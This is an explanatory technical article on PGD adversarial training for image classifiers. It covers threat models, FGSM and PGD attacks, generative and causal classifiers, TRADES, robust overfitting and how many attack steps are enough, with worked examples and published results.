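# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent in generative and causal models

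## What are adversarial attacks, generative classifiers and causal networks?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, a program slightly alters each input to increase the model's error, and the model learns from the altered input. The program usually finds the alteration with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps, each in a direction that increases the error. Researchers developed adversarial training for ordinary image classifiers, neural networks that assign pictures labels such as "cat" or "ship". They have since applied it to two less common kinds of model. Generative classifiers model what the images of each class look like. Causal networks are designed to separate the features that determine a label from those that only tend to accompany it. Researchers are interested in both partly because they hope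 the design of these models might itself make them resistant to attack.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), although similar attacks on spam filters are about a decade older. Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified correctly, and computed a barely visible change to each one. After these changes, AlexNet classified a set of unrelated photographs all as "ostrich".

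Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues altered the digits by an average of about 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the network under attack classified none of them correctly. Random noise some sixteen times stronger left the digits barely readable to people, yet about half of them still got the right label. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size. The same altered images also misled some networks with other settings or other training data, so the weakness is not just an accident of one training run.

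### The attacker and the budget

A claim that a model is robust means little unless its makers state what kind of attack they mean. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this statement the threat model, which covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want the model to output any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack).

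A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. From the gradient, the attacker learns whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss, and how fast. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs, which is closer to most real situations. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) gives the study of worst cases and the evaluation of defences as the main reasons for assuming white-box access anyway. Another reason is the old security rule that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack will also withstand every black-box attack, but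 the reverse does not hold.

The attacker's capability is usually a limit on the size of the change. Write δ for the altered image minus the original, a list with one number for each pixel value. Two ways of measuring its size are standard:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm.

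A common budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs divide by 255 before passing the image to the network. This budget lets the attacker change every value in the image at the same time, each by up to eight levels. A red value of 100, for example, can become anything from 92 to 108.

An ℓ2 budget instead limits the combined change across the whole image. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change every value by about 2.3 levels, or a single value by half the full range. The conventional budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 are therefore not comparable. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust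 models, fixed these budgets for CIFAR-10 and chose 4/255 for the ℓ∞ tests on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.

The budget is meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same. It is a measurement convention, and a real attacker could instead rotate the picture or put a sticker on the object. Carlini and colleagues grant that such limits match real threats poorly, but they argue for using them because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

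### An attack in one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest of the white-box attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, L the loss and x′ the altered image. The symbol ∇ₓL stands for the gradient described above, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative.

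Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 and the budget is eight levels. If the gradient is +0.3, brightening the pixel raises the loss, so FGSM moves the value to 108. If the gradient is −0.002, darkening the pixel raises the loss, so FGSM moves the value to 92. The second gradient is 150 times weaker than the first, but the pixel moves just as far. FGSM leaves the value unchanged only when the gradient is exactly zero.

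The attack can ignore the size of the gradient because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the gradient times the change. Each term in that sum is largest when its pixel value moves the full distance ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and moving one value doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

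Tiny changes to many inputs can do a lot of damage because their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a single linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who changes each input by ε, matching the sign of its weight, shifts the output by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the output shifts by about 0.96, although no input moves by more than about 3% of its range. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.02.

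For logistic regression, a classifier with one layer of weights, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on the altered ones, with a large ε of 0.25. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, so a single long step can miss the most damaging change. PGD therefore takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

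### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can check every change. Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly for the usual norms is NP-hard (intractable in the worst case), even for networks with a single layer.

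In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, but if the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The count is therefore an upper bound on the true number, and readers need to know which attack was used to interpret it. Many papers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

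In one strong result, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used adversarial training with a large number of computer-generated images. In a test set of 10,000 pictures, the attack made the model mislabel about 2,080 that it had previously labelled correctly.

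Robust models also tend to lose some clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar architecture, and found that the robust models still had substantially lower clean accuracy. The robust models in its ℓ∞ comparison reached 82–94% clean accuracy and 27–64% under AutoAttack, so the comparison doesn't include results as high as the one from Wu and colleagues.

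### Discriminative and generative classifiers

Most classifiers in use are discriminative, meaning they model p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. Training places the boundary between classes where it best separates the training images, but the model does not measure whether a new input resembles those images.

A generative classifier works in the opposite direction. It models p(x|y), how likely an image is among the images of a given class, and p(y), how common that class is. To classify an image, it combines the two by Bayes' rule:

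p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ_c p(x|c) p(c)

The sum in the denominator runs over all classes c and makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose cats and dogs are the only classes and are equally common, and a picture is ten times as likely under "cat" as under "dog" according to the model. The probability of "cat" is then 10/11, or about 91%, but the picture may still be extremely unlikely under both classes. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, used these likelihoods to reject suspicious inputs, which an ordinary discriminative model cannot do in the same way.

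Many generative classifiers are variational models, which explain an image by hidden variables z, such as the slant or thickness of a pen stroke, so that the exact likelihood is an integral over every possible value of z and is too expensive to compute. Training instead maximises a lower bound, a quantity that the program can estimate from samples of z and that never exceeds the true log-likelihood. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the bound is

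log p(x, y) ≥ E_q[ log ( p(x, z, y) / q(z|x, y) ) ]

where q is a second network that proposes plausible values of z for a given image and label, and E_q is the average over those proposals. The better the proposals, the closer the bound comes to the true value. When such a model classifies a picture, it again works with an approximation, and an attack on it goes through that approximation as well.

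### Causal networks

The word "causal" has two unrelated uses in machine learning. A causal language model predicts each word from the words to its left. In a causal network, the word has its everyday sense of cause and effect.

In *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023) call a network causal if it is explicitly designed to separate two kinds of information in its input. In a photograph of a cat, the causal signal is whatever makes it a picture of a cat. The confounder signal is everything else, such as the background, lighting and camera angle. These features often correlate with the label but don't determine it. For example, photographs of wild animals tend to have natural backgrounds.

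Once it has the two signals, a typical causal network applies the back-door adjustment, a formula from the theory of causal inference:

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ_s P(Y|X, s) P(s)

Y is the label, X is the image, and s is one setting of the confounders, such as "forest, evening light". P(Y|X, s) is the probability of the label given the image and that setting, and P(s) is how common the setting is across all the data. The notation do(X) means setting X from outside, which breaks its usual dependence on the confounders, whereas ordinary conditioning only observes X.

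Ordinary prediction uses nearly the same sum, but with P(s|X) in place of P(s), so it weights each setting by its probability given the particular photograph. Suppose a blurred picture shows either a cat or a lynx. For this animal shape, "cat" has a probability of 0.9 if the setting is indoors and 0.3 if it is a forest. The background makes a forest 95% likely, so ordinary prediction gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.33 and favours the lynx. The adjustment instead weights the settings by how common they are overall, whatever the background shows. If they are equally common, it gives "cat" 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6 and favours the cat.

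No network can compute this sum exactly, because the possible backgrounds and lighting conditions are endless. Some designs add random noise to the confounder signal to imitate other settings, and others sort the training images into groups with similar confounders. The formula also assumes that the network has separated the two signals properly, which is hard to verify on real photographs because nobody knows the true factors behind each image.

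Most of these networks also assume their causal graph, the diagram of what causes what, rather than discovering it from data. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) explicitly say they do this in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*. In their graph, the label, the style and any later manipulation all cause the image. Their model classifies by Bayes' rule, which makes it both a generative classifier and a causal network, so the two families overlap.

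### Why the families might differ under attack

According to Ness and colleagues, many designers of causal networks hypothesize that adversarial attacks exploit features that merely correlate with the label. For example, if a network associates a certain background texture with wild animals, an attacker can fool it by adding a trace of that texture too faint for people to notice. A network whose decision does not depend on the background should be immune to this attack. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that discriminative networks fit nuisance factors, which an attacker can then manipulate.

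The case for generative classifiers rests on another conjecture, that real images of a class fill only a thin region of the space of possible pixel patterns and that adversarial examples lie outside it. A model that estimates how likely an image is under each class could then detect these examples. Li and colleagues set out to test this idea, and noted that other researchers had challenged it with an artificial task of classifying points on spheres.

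Both arguments are plausible, but the design of the models does not establish either one. Goodfellow and colleagues' account does not require a misleading background, because many small changes can add up just as well on the pixels of the cat. A white-box attacker follows the gradient of the whole model, so the attack need not be limited to the confounder signal.

Robustness is also hard to measure in some generative and causal classifiers, because they draw random samples whenever they classify an image. Croce and colleagues kept classifiers with random steps off their leaderboard because randomness can weaken standard attacks without making the model much more robust. If a classifier that uses random samples has high robust accuracy, the result may come from its design or from an attack that handled the randomness badly.

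## What happens in one training step of PGD adversarial training?

In each training step, the program first attacks the current model on a small batch of training images, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Each adjustment changes the model slightly, so the program has to compute new attacks for the next batch. Most later work builds on the version of this procedure in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

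### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. PGD training looks for weights that make the average loss small even after an attacker has changed each image in the most damaging way the budget allows:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images x and their labels y, and the other symbols mean the same as in FGSM. The inner maximisation is the attack, which keeps the weights θ fixed and searches for the perturbation δ with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for weights that keep this highest loss low. Mądry and colleagues trace such problems to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published papers on them from 1939 onwards.

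The formula is attractive because a small enough inner maximum guarantees that no change within the budget can make the model mislabel the image. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label, so a maximum below about 0.69 is small enough because it keeps that probability above one half. However, the loss that PGD finds may be below the true maximum, so a low loss under PGD does not give this guarantee.

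### The loop

In pseudocode, with η for the learning rate (the size of each weight update), training looks like this:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    δ ← random values between −ε and +ε
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)            (step)
        δ ← clip δ to [−ε, +ε]         (projection)
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x      (keep a valid image)
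    θ ← θ − η · gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
```

Each image in the batch gets its own δ, and the last line uses the average loss over the batch. The weights do not change during the K attack steps, and δ does not change during the weight update.

Because PGD starts from a random point, the attack on an image takes a different path each time the image comes up in training. An attacker testing a finished model often runs PGD from several starting points and keeps the best result. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in doing this during training, because each image gets a new start in the next epoch (the next pass through the training data).

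An example with two pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that, in units of 1/255, the budget ε is 8, the step size α is 2, and the random start is (+3, −5). Suppose also that the gradient is positive for the first pixel and negative for the second at every step.

| Attack step | After adding α · sign(g) | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | (+3, −5) |
| 1 | (+5, −7) | (+5, −7) |
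| 2 | (+7, −9) | (+7, −8) |
| 3 | (+9, −10) | (+8, −8) |

The projection does nothing in the first step, because both values are still within the budget. In the second step it moves the second pixel back from −9 to −8, and in the third it moves both pixels back. After that the perturbation stays at (+8, −8) as long as the gradient signs stay the same. If the gradient for the second pixel turned positive at the fourth step, that pixel would move to −6.

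For an ℓ∞ budget, projecting means clipping each value separately. For an ℓ2 budget, the program scales the whole perturbation down to length ε. The second clipping line matters only for very dark or very bright pixels. For example, a pixel with an original value of 4 can darken by only 4 levels, not 8.

### Danskin's theorem

The weight update treats the perturbation δ as a constant, even though the attack would have found a slightly different δ if the weights had been slightly different. It isn't obvious that the gradient calculation can leave out this dependence.

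Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, gives conditions under which it may. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image, the inner maximum in the formula above. If a single perturbation δ* reaches this maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst-case image, because a small change in the weights moves the worst perturbation only slightly, and near a maximum such a move hardly affects the loss. Small enough steps down this gradient therefore reduce the worst-case loss.

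The theorem assumes that the program has found the exact maximum, that only one perturbation reaches it, and that the gradient with respect to the weights changes continuously. PGD training of a typical network is not guaranteed to meet any of these conditions.

Ties between perturbations cause the most interesting trouble. If several perturbations reach the maximum, the theorem gives the rate at which the worst-case loss changes in a direction h as

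φ′(θ; h) = max over all maximisers δ of h · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

A weight update is then sure to lower the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss at all of these perturbations. Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that using any single maximiser is enough. They proved that moving the weights along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and concluded that moving them the opposite way lowers it. But when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, both directions can raise it. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted the corollary with a counterexample.

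In the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher gives a version with one weight w, one perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and the loss wδ. The worst-case loss is |w|, so the best weight is w = 0, where every δ gives a loss of zero. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to w is 1, and an update with learning rate η moves w to −η, raising the worst-case loss from 0 to η. A smaller learning rate reduces this increase but never makes the update an improvement.

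Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near-ties can do similar harm when the steps are not tiny. In the same example, the maximiser at w = 0.01 is unique and the theorem holds, but a step of 0.1 takes w to −0.09 and makes the worst-case loss nine times as large.

An inexact maximum also weakens the argument. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* partly defends the argument on the grounds that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region around it, so the update at least makes progress against attacks from that region. But *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that the weight update can be misleading if the attack stops far below the true maximum, and that people usually stop the inner search early instead of trying to solve the maximization problem.

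Smoothness fails because most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so their gradient jumps at zero. Mądry and colleagues considered this harmless because training will practically never land exactly on such a point, but an ordinary-sized weight update can still cross many of them.

Latorre and colleagues also proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, which computes the update from several adversarial examples per image instead of one. On CIFAR-10 it was more stable than PGD training and raised robustness faster early on. But PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which are the networks people mostly use. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why, so the case for PGD training rests mainly on its results.

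### How good are the maxima that PGD finds?

The loss of a deep network can have many local maxima within the budget, and PGD might stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. They were also much lower on PGD-trained networks than on ordinary ones.

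The perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The loss was lower halfway between two maxima, though still well above its value at a random point. So there were many separate maxima of nearly the same height, and it made little difference which one PGD reached.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone, and that a model trained to resist it would resist the others too. They acknowledged that there might be much higher but isolated peaks that gradient methods rarely find. The experiment can't rule out such peaks, because it searched with a gradient method.

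The same finding complicates the use of Danskin's theorem, because when many separate peaks have nearly the same height, a weight update can raise the adversarial loss instead of lowering it. Cevher shows the same pattern in a set of slides and concludes that the optimised perturbations are typically not unique.

### The first results

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The model classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. For CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. That model's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

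These figures were striking in 2017. With ordinary training, the same CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% clean accuracy but only 3.5% accuracy under the 20-step attack. The CIFAR-10 result is now of historical interest because the 2025 model by Wu and colleagues is far more robust at the same budget.

Part of the success on MNIST came from thresholding that the network learned during training. Mądry and colleagues found that the trained model used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each acted as a threshold, setting dark pixels to zero and passing on bright ones. Since the digits are nearly black and white, a change of 0.3 often doesn't move a pixel across the threshold. Colour photographs have many intermediate values, which may be one reason the CIFAR-10 figure was so much lower. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD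 made it misclassify every test image.

Network size also mattered. Very small MNIST networks could learn the digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and robust accuracy from 43.7% to 45.8%. A robust model has to give the same label to every point in a region around each image, which can require a much more complicated boundary between classes.

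### What a training step costs

For each batch, ordinary training needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. PGD training needs K of each for the attack and one more of each for the weight update, so with ten attack steps it needs eleven times as many passes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) write in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that the slowdown is typically more than tenfold.

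Ordinary training on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, takes 5.5 million forward and backward passes on single images over 110 epochs. Ten-step PGD training takes 60.5 million over the same number of epochs. The number of PGD steps, which the next section covers, largely determines the amount of computation.

FreeAT saves computation by using each backward pass to get both the image gradient and the weight gradient. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports 45.66% robust accuracy for FreeAT under AutoAttack, against 52.19% for ten-step PGD training with the same network. FreeAT's clean accuracy was about two points higher, at 88.17%.

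### Clean examples, adversarial examples or both

Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples only. A program can also include the clean images, with a weight a between 0 and 1 to set the balance:

a · L(θ, x + δ, y) + (1 − a) · L(θ, x, y)

With a = 1 this is PGD training. There is little evidence that mixing protects clean accuracy, though in principle it should. Zhang and colleagues tested a model trained on the sum of the clean and adversarial terms, which reached 85.25% clean accuracy and 45.89% under a 20-step attack. In the same comparison, the original model from Mądry and colleagues reached 87.30% and 47.04%. The two models came from different teams, so the small gap doesn't show that mixing does harm.

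A better-known alternative is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues designed to control the balance between clean and robust accuracy. They started from an exact split of the errors under attack. Some images are wrong even without an attack. The rest are right when clean but lie so close to the boundary between classes that an attacker can push them across. TRADES has one term for each group:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

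Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the labels for image x. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the second term using the KL divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the weight given to stability.

Suppose a model assigns a clean picture of a cat probabilities of 70% for "cat" and 30% for "dog", and the attack changes these to 40% and 60%. The clean loss is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.357. The divergence is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.6) ≈ 0.184. With β = 6, the TRADES loss is about 0.357 + 6 × 0.184 ≈ 1.46. PGD training would use only the loss on the attacked picture, which is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92.

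The inner loop also changes, with the attack now searching for the image whose prediction differs most from the clean prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. At δ = 0 the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero, so the program adds a little random noise before the first step. The second term needs no label, so training can also use unlabelled photographs.

In a test with a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues varied β and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step attack:

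| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about four points and raises robust accuracy by 18. Increasing it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises robust accuracy by only one. On MNIST, clean accuracy hardly changes.

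Zhang and colleagues also give an artificial example where the conflict is unavoidable. Points on a line belong to two classes that alternate in stripes as wide as the attack budget. A perfect classifier labels every clean point correctly, but its robust accuracy is zero because an attacker can move any point into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack. The example is weaker evidence about photographs, because moving a point into the next stripe also changes its true class, and a sensible budget for images is meant to prevent such changes.

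With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost ten points more than the model from Mądry and colleagues under the same kind of attack. It also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. Later work showed that much of its lead over the Mądry model had causes other than the TRADES method itself.

### Batch normalisation and weight decay

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals by their mean and variance. In "train" mode, a layer computes these from the current batch and also updates running averages of them for use on test images. In "eval" mode, it uses the stored averages and leaves them unchanged. The weight update runs in train mode, but a practitioner has to choose a mode for the K attack passes.

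Mądry and colleagues used train mode for the attack, and Zhang and colleagues used eval mode. When Pang and colleagues compared the two on six network designs, eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed robust accuracy under AutoAttack by less than 0.4 points in either direction. They recommend eval mode because, in train mode, adversarial examples from the attack's intermediate steps also enter the running average.

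Weight decay, a setting that pulls all weights slightly towards zero during training, had a much larger effect. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 in PGD training, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.43% to 52.19%. Clean accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so someone who tunes a model on clean images would miss the difference. The 21 earlier methods they surveyed used values from 0.0001 to 0.0005, so some reported gains may come from weight decay and not from the new method.

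### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that the final model from PGD training can be less robust than a checkpoint, or copy of the model, saved earlier in training. With ordinary training, the last checkpoint is usually about as good as any. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues for 200 epochs, lowering the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. The test error under a ten-step attack fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end, although the error on attacked training images kept falling.

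Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, and they found it on all four image collections they tried. In terms of robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, their results were:

| Images | Budget | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

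Larger networks had better checkpoints, but they lost robustness by the end of training just as smaller ones did. Lowering the learning rate more gradually didn't prevent the decline, and it made the best checkpoint worse.

These results changed how TRADES compares with plain PGD training. The published TRADES code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops one epoch later, close to its peak robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues let it run to the end, its error under attack rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, had an error of 42.3%, slightly lower than the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES against the same attack. Pang and colleagues later compared the two methods with the same weight decay, batch-normalisation mode and network. TRADES had 53.80% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and PGD training had 51.93%, but TRADES was about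 two points behind in clean accuracy. Most of its original ten-point lead had disappeared, and the remaining difference looks like a trade-off between robust and clean accuracy.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score on the test images would make the reported result too favourable and comparisons between training methods hard to trust. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them during training and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. On a smaller network, this checkpoint had a test error of 46.9%, only slightly above the 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images.

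They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, such as stronger weight decay and covering random patches of the training images, but none of them did better on its own than stopping early. Combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier, reduced the error to 40.2%.

The decline is worse with large budgets and fairly mild at 2/255, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025). *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists remedies including softer training labels and adversarial weight perturbation, which applies small worst-case changes to the weights as well as the images. Other methods identify the adversarial examples that drive the overfitting and change how the model trains on them, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports.

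Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) propose a more radical change, to the min-max problem itself, in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. They object to using one loss for both the attack and the training, because a high cross-entropy loss doesn't always mean a wrong label. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct label with a probability of 0.40 and two wrong labels with 0.30 each, so the model is still right with a loss of 0.92. Another perturbation gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.50, so the model is wrong with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy will choose the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

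In their method, BETA, the attack instead maximises the gap between a wrong label's score and the correct label's score. It does this for each wrong label and keeps the perturbation with the largest gap. The weight update then uses cross-entropy as before. With ten classes, BETA runs nine attacks per image instead of one. In Cevher's learning curves on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack declined late in PGD training but not in BETA training.

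*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which presents the same method, says in one place that it "eliminates robust overfitting" and in another only that it mitigates it. These results come from the method's developers. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure mode of adversarial training, which early stopping and averaging the weights of several checkpoints only partly relieve.

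## Why use several attack steps, and how many are enough?

PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so unlike FGSM, it can correct its direction. The number of steps needed depends on the step size and on whether the attack is used for training or testing. Researchers usually train with seven to ten steps and test with 20 or more.

### A one-pixel example

An image with a single pixel is enough to show how one step can fail. Measure the perturbation δ in units of 1/255, set the budget ε to 8, and suppose the loss is

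L(δ) = −(δ − 3)²

The loss has its maximum of 0 at δ = 3 and falls on both sides. At the unaltered pixel, δ = 0, the loss is −9 and its gradient is positive, so FGSM moves the full budget to δ = 8. The loss there is −25, which is better for the model than no attack.

With a step size α of 2, PGD moves to 2 and then to 4. The gradient is negative at 4, so the next step goes back to 2, and the attack keeps alternating between these two points, each one unit from the peak. With α = 4, the first step lands on 4 and the second returns to 0.

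| Attack | Positions of δ | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −9 |
| FGSM | 0, 8 | −25 |
| 20 steps of size 2 | 0, 2, 4, 2, … 4 | −1 |
| 40 steps of size 4 | 0, 4, 0, 4, … 0 | −9 |

Forty large steps can therefore be weaker than twenty small ones. An attack that stores the best point it has visited would do better here, returning δ = 4 instead of δ = 0. Smaller steps also help, since with α = 1 the attack reaches the peak in three steps and stays there because the gradient is zero.

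### How far an attack can reach

Steps can also be too small. An attack can move a pixel by at most the number of steps times the step size. This distance should be compared with the width of the allowed region, which is 16/255 for a budget of 8/255 in each direction.

Ten steps of 2/255 cover 20/255, which is enough to cross the region's full width of 16/255. Seven steps of the same size cover only 14/255, so if the gradient keeps the same sign, a pixel that starts within 2/255 of the wrong edge can't reach the other edge. With a uniformly random start, that applies to one pixel in eight. An attack that starts from the unaltered image needs only four steps to reach either edge. In practice the gradient sometimes changes sign, and each reversal reduces the net distance the pixel moves.

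Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of 2/255, which cover seven-eighths of the region's width, and tested with 20 steps, which cover 40/255. Their MNIST training attack used 40 steps of 0.01, which cover 0.4 of a region 0.6 wide. That is two-thirds of the width, a smaller share than in the CIFAR-10 training attack despite almost six times as many steps. Both models became robust, so a training attack doesn't have to cross the whole region. A short reach is harder to justify in a test, because the attack may stop before it reaches a damaging perturbation.

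### What extra steps and restarts gain

The first few steps matter most. On the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, going from one step to seven lowered the measured robust accuracy by about six points, and going to 20 lowered it by about four more. They report that other settings did not lower it significantly further.

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) lists results for six CIFAR-10 models under 20 and 100 attack steps. The 80 extra steps lowered robust accuracy by 0.3 to 1.4 points.

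An attacker can also use the extra computation to restart from new random points. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that nine extra starts barely strengthened the attack on ImageNet models. On the MNIST model, however, adding 19 starts strengthened the attack more than adding 60 steps did.

| Model | Weaker attack | Stronger attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
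| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (Mądry and colleagues) | 1 step | 7 steps | 56.1% → 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (Mądry and colleagues) | 7 steps | 20 steps | 50.0% → 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, TRADES (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) | 20 steps | 100 steps | 56.6% → 55.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 (Mądry and colleagues) | 40 steps, 1 start | 100 steps, 1 start | 93.2% → 91.8% |
| MNIST, 0.3 (Mądry and colleagues) | 40 steps, 1 start | 40 steps, 20 starts | 93.2% → 90.4% |
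| ImageNet, 4/255 (Wong and colleagues) | 50 steps, 1 start | 50 steps, 10 starts | 30.3% → 30.2% |

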